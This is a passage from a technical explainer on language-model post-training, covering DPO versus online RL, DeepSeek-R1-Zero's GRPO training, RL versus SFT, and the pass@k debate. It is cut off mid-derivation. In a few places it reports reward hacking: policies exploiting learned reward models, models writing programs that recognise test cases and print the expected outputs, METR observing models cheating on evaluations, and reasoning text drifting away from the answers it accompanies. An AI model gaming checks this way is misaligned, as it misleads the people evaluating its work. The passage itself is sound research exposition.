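L(DPO) = −E[log σ(β·log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β·log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)))].

A policy trained this way implies a reward for every reply, based on how much more likely the reply has become than in the base model. Suppose β = 1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred summary and halved that of the rejected one. The implied rewards then differ by log 2 + log 2 = log 4, which corresponds to an 80% chance that a labeller favours the preferred summary.

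Over-optimisation can still occur without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge the outputs of DPO and related methods, and the win rates followed Gao and colleagues' formula for RL.

DPO is simpler than RL, and in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two have the same optimum under certain conditions. The main condition is that reward models and policies correspond one-to-one. The reward model that best fits the preference pairs then corresponds to the policy that best fits them, and RL only converts the first into the second. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the network can represent the optimal policy.

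Sampling from the model also cannot add information about what people want. The reward model is trained only on the human judgements in the pairs, so its scores for fresh summaries contain no additional human judgement. Converting the pairs into a reward model can only lose information. Yet Swamy and colleagues cite comparisons from universities, companies and open-source developers in which training on fresh samples beat training on fixed pairs.

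### The same optimiser with old and new pairs

Swamy and colleagues looked for the cause in a controlled experiment with the Reddit summaries and Pythia, a family of open language models. Earlier studies had often compared DPO with a different RL algorithm, so the algorithm could have caused the difference in results. In this experiment, they used the DPO loss in both arms and changed only the data.

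For the offline version, the researchers trained an SFT model on the fixed human pairs. For the online version, they first trained a reward model on those pairs, starting from the same SFT model with an added layer that outputs a score. The SFT model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed a new pair. Training on the new pairs used the same settings and number of steps as the offline version.

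With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO clearly beat offline DPO. Its win rate stayed 10 to 12 points higher when Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the preference dataset. Online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without additional human data. To check that extra training alone wasn't responsible, they also ran a second pass over the fixed pairs. To rule out that the online models were benefiting from a quirk in GPT-4o's judgments, they measured how well each policy fitted the human pairs while staying near its starting point. The online models did better on this measure too.

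### Explanations that fall short

One explanation is that feedback is more useful on answers the model is likely to give. Swamy and colleagues attribute this view to Tang and colleagues (2024), who reached it after ruling out others, but object that it lacks a mechanism. A reward model trained on the old pairs labels the fresh samples, and in principle one could compute the best policy for that reward model without drawing any samples.

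Swamy and colleagues tested whether the fresh pairs, though redundant, make the best policy easier to find, just as extra numbers make a sudoku easier to solve even when the original numbers already determine the answer. They generated fresh pairs for additional posts, nearly tripling the training set. The win rate barely changed, though it should have improved if redundant examples made the search easier.

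Reward models might also make better use of varied data than policies do, and the human comparisons covered summaries from many different models. So the researchers built a narrower dataset, in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online DPO still improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, but when it started from the SFT model, it only matched offline DPO.

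The last explanation they tested is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar text than policies do. They compared how well three kinds of model predicted preferences on held-out pairs: an ordinary reward model, a policy whose token probabilities serve as the reward, and a policy whose token probabilities are measured relative to the base model's, as in DPO. The ordinary reward model did best and the DPO version worst. The three ranked in the same order in best-of-n tests with large n. The explanation is therefore correct but incomplete, because it doesn't account for why models that start from the same network and learn from the same pairs should differ even on familiar text.

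### The generation-verification gap

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the generation-verification gap, the difference in difficulty between producing a good output and recognising one. They illustrate it with a maze. Recognising a good route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and a few examples are enough to teach that. To produce one, a policy needs to know which way to turn at every point, which takes examples from all over the maze.

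A reward model for summaries is like the first kind of learner, because it judges a finished text. A policy has to give a probability to each next token, so it must account for how good the summaries that could follow that token will be. DPO has to learn this harder task directly from the preference pairs, while the two-stage method uses the pairs to learn a simpler reward model, then uses computation to work out the corresponding policy.

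The proof that the two methods share an optimum doesn't rule out this result, because it concerns the best fit among all possible reward models and policies. Neural networks tend to find simple solutions first, and a simple reward takes fewer examples to learn. If training settles on a simple reward, RL searches only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches all policies. With unlimited preference data, RL's advantage should disappear, because the pairs would then determine the policy completely. The steady gap of 10 to 12 points is consistent with this only if the Reddit dataset is still far too small to determine the policy.

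Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model to test whether judging summaries is easier than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

They then made the gap smaller in two ways and predicted that the advantage of fresh samples would go.

In the first test, the models wrote two-word summaries, at most about a tenth of the previous maximum length. Writing a two-word summary takes almost no planning, so choosing the words is about as hard as judging them. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point.

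The second test made judging harder by replacing preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many of a summary's words appear in the same order in the reference. To apply it, a judge has to know the reference for every post, and anyone who knows the reference can get a perfect score by copying it. Online DPO did not improve the policy in this test. Another pass of offline DPO improved it slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

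Both predictions came true, but both results have other possible causes. There are far fewer two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed set of pairs probably covers a larger share of the relevant ones. And a reward model cannot infer an unseen reference from the post, so its ROUGE-L scores may have been too inaccurate to help any policy. The comparison of models as judges of held-out pairs is stronger evidence because it involves no fresh samples. In that comparison, the reward model had learned more from the same pairs than the policies had.

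### Replies that no pair mentions

The main rival explanation is coverage, or how much of what the policy might generate appears in the preference data. Swamy and colleagues attribute this explanation to Song and colleagues (2024), who proved that DPO needs better coverage than RL, and to Xu and colleagues (2024), who added theoretical and experimental support.

The problem is that the DPO loss doesn't directly constrain the probability of summaries that are missing from the comparisons. Suppose a base model can produce three summaries of a post, A, B and C, and the only comparison in the data ranks A above B. C is nonsense, but nobody has compared it with anything.

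| Summary | Base model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (preferred) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B (rejected) | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C (in no pair) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

In both policies, A's probability relative to the base model is four times B's, so the DPO loss is the same even though policy 2 writes nonsense 70% of the time. RL measures the KL divergence on the policy's own samples, which would often include C under policy 2. The divergence is 0.16 for policy 1 and 1.08 for policy 2, so the penalty favours policy 1 even if the reward model fails to mark C down. If the reward model does detect nonsense, C also gets a lower score. A real network can't usually shift so much probability onto one summary without affecting others, but the DPO loss doesn't prevent it from drifting in that direction.

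Swamy and colleagues accept that coverage contributes to the gap but doubt that it explains all of it. They point out that adding a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO narrows the gap to full RL without closing it, and that some offline methods do well with no term tying the policy to the base model. They also note that their online and offline runs used the same loss, including the same comparison with a reference model. This last argument is weak, because the loss covers what the policy currently writes when it is computed on fresh pairs, but may not when it is computed on old ones.

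The results on the narrow dataset fit the coverage explanation at least as well as the generation-verification gap. When every fixed pair came from the SFT model, fresh samples from that same model gave no advantage, although judging summaries was still easier than writing them. Fresh samples helped again once offline DPO had changed the policy, and by then the old pairs no longer covered what it wrote. The two explanations are compatible, because a reward model can be easier to learn than a policy, and fresh samples can let it score what the policy now writes.

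### Fresh samples with fresh labels

In that experiment a fixed reward model judged the new summaries. If people judge them instead, each round does add information. Stiennon and colleagues' data included over 8,000 human comparisons between two summaries by the same partly trained RL policy, so later reward models learned from the kind of text that RL was producing.

Gao and colleagues use their RL formula to estimate the benefit of new reward models. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final gold reward rises by β·d·log k. With the invented values used earlier, four rounds would raise the peak from 1.08 to about 2.6. They did not test this prediction, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very short. The formula predicts no improvement in the error from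 noise, which is part of α.

Even with fresh labels, people judge only what the policy writes, so a reply as rare as the rebooking in the customer-service example will seldom get a label. Exploratory preference optimisation, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2024, makes unusual replies more likely by adding a term to the DPO loss that lowers the probability of the base model's typical replies. People or another source of preferences then compare the policy's replies, and the next round of training uses their choices. Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds a nearly optimal policy even if the base model seldom writes good replies.

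An optimistic learner treats uncertainty as a reason to try something. Suppose past comparisons place the quality of an ordinary reply between 0.45 and 0.55, and that of an unusual one between −0.5 and 1.2. The learner tries the unusual reply because it might be much better, and a new label soon shows whether it is. Without new labels, the same optimism would push the policy towards replies with the least reliable scores, which is how over-optimisation begins.

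## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a language model trained on checked answers alone

The reward models for Reddit summaries became unreliable once a policy had moved far enough from the text they were trained on. In mathematics and programming, a short program can often replace the reward model by checking whether the final answer is right. A score from such a check is called a verifiable reward. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a language model post-trained entirely with reinforcement learning (RL) on verifiable rewards. It had no worked solutions to imitate, so whatever it learned after pre-training came from its own attempts and their scores.

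### Problems with answers but no solutions

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter network pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They skipped supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model's exploration. They trained the model on reasoning problems that included 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles.

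Guo and colleagues used a fixed prompt that instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers, with no advice on how to reason. A mathematics answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and a program had to pass a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, was for using the markers correctly. Guo and colleagues left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check automatically. They also avoided learned reward models for these problems because they had found that policies exploit them in long training runs.

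### One step of group relative policy optimisation

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), judges each answer against other answers to the same question. One step works as follows.

1. The program picks 32 questions, and the current model writes 16 answers to each at temperature 1.
2. The checks give each answer a reward r.
3. Within each group of 16, the program subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (r − mean)/std.
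4. It adjusts the network so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

In a smaller group of eight answers, two of them correct and all in the right format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. More generally, if a share p of the group is correct, the advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for correct answers and −√(p/(1 − p)) for wrong ones.

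| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A correct answer is strongly reinforced when most others in its group are wrong. But if the answers in a group are all wrong or all correct, every reward equals the group's mean, so the group gives no training signal. When the model rarely solves a problem, most groups for that problem are all wrong and it learns nothing from them. Problems it practically never solves need some other help, such as hints.

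The full objective also limits how far the model moves. Writing ρ for the probability of an answer under the changing model divided by its probability when it was sampled, GRPO maximises the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an answer with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is 1.2 times as likely as when the model wrote it. Guo and colleagues used ε = 10, a much looser limit, for R1's first round of RL because tight limits remove the training signal from many tokens.

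The KL penalty hardly restricted R1-Zero. Its weight β was 0.001, and in the customer-service example a β that small would multiply the odds of a correct reply by e^1000. Every 400 steps, the latest policy became the new reference model π_ref, so the model could keep moving away from its starting point. In practice, R1-Zero was limited by which answers it happened to sample. It wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps, and sampling at temperature 1 was its only source of exploration.

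An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial answer. This network is usually about as large as the model being trained, and the prediction is hard because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead. On a set of mathematics problems, PPO with its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it did nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's main benefit is therefore that it needs less memory and computation.

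### From 15.6% to 77.9%

Guo and colleagues tracked the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, the mathematics competition DeepSeek also used to test its distilled students. First-attempt accuracy, averaged over many samples, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% according to the January 2025 preprint, or to 77.9% according to the version published in *Nature* that September. Both versions report 86.7% when the model answers each question several times and only its most common answer is scored.

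The published version reports a jump in accuracy at step 8,200, when the researchers raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The preprint's lower figure may come from a model saved before that change. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, gives a starting point of about 40% instead of 15.6%, but that is the score of DeepSeek-V3, which had already undergone conventional post-training.

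V3, which was trained from the same base model, scored 39.2%, about half of R1-Zero's result. R1-Zero also did far better than the average human entrant, though the best entrants can get every question right. R1-Zero's post-training used no demonstrations, so there is no demonstrators' score to compare with its own. Its pre-training data did include a great deal of mathematics written by people, but nobody has compared its performance with theirs.

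Leaked test questions could also explain a high score. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematics texts from the pre-training data because they shared sequences of ten word-like units with test questions or solutions. This method misses paraphrases, and the data extends past the date of the 2024 competition, so it could still include that competition's questions. But R1, a later model built with help from R1-Zero, was trained before the 2025 competition's questions were released and scored 75% on them, so leakage can't explain most of the ability.

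As accuracy rose, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Accuracy improved most on difficult problems. On a set of competition questions graded by difficulty, accuracy at the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%, while the easiest levels reached 90–95% early and stayed there.

Longer reasoning seems to help in a way that repeated short attempts don't, because a model can return to an earlier mistake within one long attempt but can't build on its work across separate ones. On AIME 2024, taking the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, raised its score only from 9.3% to 13.4%. GPT-4o has a different base model from R1-Zero, though, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much of R1-Zero's gain came from length.

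### Was the self-checking new?

During training, R1-Zero stopped partway through an algebra problem, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here," and went back over its steps. Its post-training had included no demonstrations of this behavior. Guo and colleagues say that checking and reflection "appeared to emerge organically" from RL.

The paper's evidence is a count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", which rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. But the answers also grew much longer, which would raise the count of almost any word. A fivefold rise also implies that the model used some of these words from the start.

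Critics argue that the behaviour was already in the base model. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar self-correction in answers sampled from DeepSeek-V3-Base, before any RL. They also traced part of the lengthening to a common form of GRPO that divides each answer's loss by its length. If two wrong answers have the same advantage and one is ten times as long, the longer one gets a tenth of the penalty per token, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Some of the extra length may therefore not reflect better reasoning.

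DeepSeek's account of its own data partly supports the critics. The web pages used in pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add them deliberately. Guo and colleagues accept that the base model had seen a lot of reasoning and could already produce plausible solutions, from which RL picked out the good ones.

DeepSeek's researchers also tested whether the gains from RL depended on the model having seen traces from earlier reasoning models. They used RL to train Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 updates, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. So RL can produce large gains without such traces. The gains may still depend on ordinary human writing, in which people often notice and correct their mistakes.

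Most likely, the base model already checked its own work occasionally, and RL made this common because answers that included self-checking were more often correct. This is still a large change in the model's behavior. Whether RL also lets models solve new problems is disputed, because some models improve at pass@1 after such training but not at pass@k (Wen, Liu and Zheng, 2025).

### Why R1 went back to demonstrations

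R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within one answer, and its reasoning was hard to read. It was also poor at tasks outside its training, scoring 46.6% on a test of following instructions, compared with 86.1% for V3. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages.

| Model | Stage just completed | AIME 2024 | Following instructions (IF-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9% | 46.6% |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT on a few thousand examples | 59.0% | 71.7% |
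| R1 Dev2 | RL on reasoning problems | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT on about 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| R1 | RL on reasoning and general tasks | 79.8% | 83.3% |

Most of the reasoning in these demonstrations came from models. For the first few thousand, R1-Zero wrote several answers to each problem, and the researchers kept those that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some in a conversational style, V3 rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues say they did this mainly to make a better product, and warn that the first-person style may lead users to trust the model too much.

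The demonstrations made the model easier to use but weakened its reasoning somewhat, and they do not explain why R1 reasons well. AIME accuracy dropped by 19 points after the first stage, and RL then recovered most of the loss. The finished R1 beat R1-Zero slightly on AIME but scored lower on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on graduate-level science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). On ARC Prize's puzzles, R1 scored 15% and R1-Zero 14%.

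The last stage used learned reward models for general requests, where no program can check the answer. Guo and colleagues added these only in the final 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because training with them for longer led the language model to exploit them. In one run, the reward from a helpfulness model kept rising while the language model's performance on programming contests fell.

### Reinforcement learning or distillation

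DeepSeek also tested whether it is better to train a smaller model with RL or to have it imitate a larger one. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science, and compared the result with the 32-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate R1's answers.

| Test | RL on its own attempts | SFT on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
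| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The model trained by imitation scored higher on every test. But the comparison leaves out the compute used to produce the demonstrations, which came from a model about twenty times as large that had gone through its own long RL run. The smaller model benefited from the larger one's exploration, so a developer with no stronger model to copy could not use this method.

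The success of RL seems to depend partly on the size of the base model. Early in the project, DeepSeek tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves. Qwen2-Math-7B later improved with RL, so size isn't decisive. Its specialised mathematical training may have made the difference.

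### Imitating one's own correct answers

Imitation becomes similar to RL when a model imitates its own outputs. In STaR (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a model writes reasoning and an answer for each problem, a program discards the attempts with wrong answers, and SFT trains the model on the rest. The cycle then repeats. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used a similar method, ReST-EM, on mathematics and programming problems. Models trained on their own correct solutions did better than models trained on human-written ones.

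This is RL with a reward of one or zero. In its simplest form, RL changes the network in the direction

E[r(y)·∇log π(y | x)], with y drawn from π,

where ∇ stands for the direction in which the network's parameters must change to raise the quantity after it. If r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wrong answers drop out. What remains is the SFT update on the model's own correct answers. The match is exact only while the answers are fresh. STaR and ReST-EM collect a large batch and train on it for some time, so the model moves away from the one that wrote the answers.

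As the weight β on the KL penalty approaches zero, the best policy under reinforcement learning gives only the base model's correct answers, in their original proportions. Perfect imitation of the filtered answers would produce the same policy.

The methods differ in which problems they weight most heavily. The table shows how strongly each method raises p, the chance that the model solves a problem, assuming large groups and, for SFT, the same number of correct answers from every problem.

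| Chance of solving the problem, p | Plain RL: 1 | GRPO: 1/√(p(1 − p)) | SFT on correct answers: 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 99% | 1 | 10 | 1 |

SFT on filtered answers puts the most weight on hard problems that the model solves at least once. GRPO also gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always gets right, where it penalises the rare mistakes heavily.

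DeepSeek also used this kind of filtering. About 600,000 of the examples for R1's second round of SFT were correct answers that the partly trained model had written.

### The same problems, with and without solutions

Wei considers it well accepted that language models learn to solve math word problems better through RL than through SFT on human-written solutions. Several researchers have tested this by applying both methods to the same problems.

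*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a navigation task and a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, then as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. RL improved the model under both sets of rules, while SFT improved it under the old rules and made it worse under the new ones. However, the RL runs began with some SFT, because without it the model did not follow the required output format.

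In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) dispute the general conclusion. They attribute much of the failure to training prompts that always state the same rules in the same way, which lets a model ignore the rules and still fit the data. When they varied the instructions and included worked reasoning in the demonstrations, SFT matched or beat RL on changed versions of such tasks. The original result may therefore be due more to narrow demonstrations than to imitation itself.

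In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues controlled more of the conditions. They pre-trained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. They trained each copy in three separate ways: with GRPO, with SFT, and with SFT followed by GRPO. All three used the same problems, but the model trained with GRPO alone was given only the final answers. They ran each method until it stopped improving.

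On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, RL raised the first-attempt accuracy of a model pre-trained on only 4 billion tokens from about 2% to 18%. With 10 billion or more tokens of pre-training, RL alone beat SFT and matched the two combined. Learning to format an answer probably explains little of the improvement, because the prompts for the copies without further training included eight worked examples that showed the format.

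The result depends on how many solutions are used for SFT. The main comparison used one per problem, chosen at random from an average of 23 in the dataset. With all the solutions, SFT followed by RL had the best first-attempt accuracy, and SFT alone was the most likely to solve a problem at least once in 8 or 32 attempts. RL can reward many ways of solving a problem, while a single solution demonstrates only one, so training on varied demonstrations removes much of RL's advantage.

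On harder, competition-level problems, RL from the saved copies was less effective than SFT. Pre-training a larger model, with four billion parameters, raised the scores but not the gain from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the smaller model's pre-training increased the gain substantially, and RL then matched SFT. Drawing more samples per problem did not change the final result. The quality of what the model could already write seems to have limited RL.

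SFT also lowered average scores on six tests unrelated to mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while RL left them almost unchanged. RL may preserve these other abilities because it trains on text to which the model already assigns high probability. Bansal and colleagues preserved them while still using demonstrations by averaging an SFT update and an RL update at every step, but first-attempt accuracy was then lower than with either method alone.

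These results warrant caution because some RL runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve at all, and the reported results come from the runs that worked. The models are also very small by current standards. Bansal and colleagues cite Limozin and colleagues (2026), who warn that several papers on mixing SFT with RL used SFT baselines that were too weak, and that ordinary SFT followed by RL can match or beat the new methods when implemented correctly.

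### What an answer check misses

Checking only the final answer rewards any method that reaches it. If a model guesses on a multiple-choice science question with four options, a quarter of its guesses will be right on average. In a typical group of eight, two guesses are right and get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if the model had worked out the answer. This luck averages out over many questions, because guessing earns no advantage on average. But training does reinforce a flawed method that reliably gives the right answer.

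Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model's written reasoning is related to its answer. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model with verifiable rewards on 40 kinds of puzzle and took two measurements before and after training.

- To find out whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the text off at successive points, made the model answer at once, and compared the probability of its final answer with the probability after the full text. If the two hardly differed, the model had settled on its answer before it began to reason.
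- To find out whether the reasoning could be followed, they removed the answer from it and gave the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. If the reasoning was complete, the other model should reach the same answer both times.

Accuracy generally rose with training, but the first measure fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On a task that involved rearranging matrices, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to vague plans with no intermediate results.

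On tasks where the reasoning mattered little, a model trained to answer directly did about as well. The puzzles were probably simple enough to solve without writing anything down, which is less likely for a competition problem that takes R1 thousands of tokens. Yu and colleagues also repaired much of the damage, either with a small amount of SFT on good reasoning before RL or by adding the two measures to the reward. Changing the reward kept accuracy as high as before.

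A model can also cheat on the check, for example by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs. If an automatic check misses this during training, the model receives the full reward. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has found recent models cheating in its evaluations, so their measured ability depends partly on whether cheating counts as success.

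## The pass@k dispute: new ability or old ability made reliable

R1-Zero learned only from its own attempts, so training could reinforce an answer only if the model had already produced it. The finished model might still solve problems its base model could not, because thousands of small updates can add up to a large change. Since 2025, researchers have used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, to debate whether this happens. Several have found that models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) solve more problems than their base models when each gets one attempt per problem, but fewer when each gets hundreds.

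### How the curves can cross

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k,

and its score on a benchmark is the average over the problems. Suppose a benchmark has two problems and the base model solves each of them 2% of the time. After RL, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts, k | Base model | After RL |
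|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 8 | 15% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The base model overtakes the trained model at 35 attempts only because training lowered p on the second problem. If RL had raised p or left it unchanged on every problem, the trained model would do at least as well at every k. A true crossing therefore proves that training lowered p on at least one problem, but not that it lowered p to zero. If p on the second problem had fallen to 0.2%, the trained model would still solve it within 256 attempts 40% of the time, and within 4,096 attempts almost always.

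In practice nobody knows p. Researchers draw n samples for each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. With 10 samples, 2 of them correct, and k = 5, it is 56/252, so the estimate is 78%. Putting c/n = 20% into the first formula gives 67%, and this shortcut is too low on average. The unbiased estimate has a weakness at the right-hand end of a curve, where k equals n. There each problem counts simply as solved or not solved, and a single lucky sample can change the result.

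### Where base models overtook

The dispute took its present form with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared each of several models that other groups had trained with RL with the model it started from. For mathematics these were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They also tested two programming models and one that solves geometry problems from pictures. The largest k was usually 128, and 1,024 on the small sets of competition problems.

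The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO-32B, both known for their results on the AIME 2024 competition, led their base models on that test by nearly 30 points at k = 1 but fell behind as k increased.

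The trained models solved very few problems that their starting models did not. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a subset of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves on 2,000 competition-style problems and tested it on 821 others.

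| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems and by 3 on new ones, while pass@256 on the new problems fell by more than 4 points. Much of the later improvement seems to have been limited to problems the model had already practised.

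The RL-trained models did not always lose to the base model. Yue and colleagues tried six RL algorithms, and three finished very slightly above the base model at k = 256 on the new problems. All six did so on MATH-500, an easier set where the base model already reached 96.2%. Differences this small are closer to a tie than to a win for either side.

### What distillation adds

A student model trained on R1's reasoning traces had a clearly higher pass@k than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every k that Yue and colleagues tried. They conclude that distillation, unlike RL, introduces new patterns of reasoning.

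Li and Liu's objection to unequal comparisons applies here, since the student received the results of a much larger model's long search and the RL model received only final answers. Still, a network of this size can evidently learn to solve more problems than its own RL run taught it to, so its capacity probably did not limit RL. The more likely limit was the solutions it sampled during training.

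Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) made a closer comparison in *The Invisible Leash*. They trained the same base model, again Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on one dataset of about 103,000 problems, once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and once with RL. On Minerva, RL solved 40.8% of problems on the first attempt and SFT solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and RL 55.1%. Compared with the base model, SFT kept or raised the number of problems solved on all six benchmarks, while RL lowered it on four. The worked solutions gave SFT information that RL lacked, but the base model lacked it too and still beat RL on Minerva with 256 attempts.

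### The conclusion and the evidence for it

In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, RL rarely added a problem to the set a model could solve, and it often removed some. They conclude that every line of reasoning the trained models use was already available in their base models, which therefore set an upper limit on what RL can do. That conclusion is broader than their data support, because the results cover only the models, training methods and numbers of samples they tested.

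Yue and colleagues have less evidence for their claim about lines of reasoning. For two AIME problems, they measured the probability that the base model assigns to 16 answers from the trained model. These answers were about as probable as the more typical of the base model's own answers. Two problems are too few to show that this holds in general, and the single new programming problem is a small exception. In the slides for their NeurIPS 2025 talk, they limit the claim to current RL in the open-source community and call the discovery of new strategies an open challenge.

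Later work supports their view of ordinary, fairly short RL runs. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at 29 school mathematics problems from GSM8K that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. However, "wrong" meant wrong when the model always took its most probable token. When sampling, the base model got these problems right 23.5% of the time on a single attempt and 91% of the time within 16. The result shows that most of the improvement on an easy benchmark comes from more reliably solving problems the base model could already solve some of the time, but it is weak evidence about problems with a success rate of one in ten thousand.

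Du and colleagues also examined a second small model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits another network's internal activity into parts people can interpret. RL had mainly strengthened parts connected with layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around an answer. When the researchers added those parts to the pre-RL model's activity, its accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, about the same as the 17.5% that RL achieved. This score counts only right answers inside the right markers. Accuracy regardless of markers changed much less, but it rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after 2,000 more training steps, so the researchers credit longer training with a modest gain in reasoning itself.

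### Why training can lose problems

It is not obvious why a model should get worse at anything when it receives rewards only for being right. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, explain it by the fact that all problems share the same parameters. When training changes the probability of an answer y to a problem x, it also changes the probability of another answer y′ to another problem x′, by about

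Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η·K·A.

Here η is the size of the training step and A is the advantage of the first answer, as in GRPO. K measures how similarly the two answers depend on the network's parameters. It is the inner product of their gradients, the directions in which the parameters would move to make each answer more likely.

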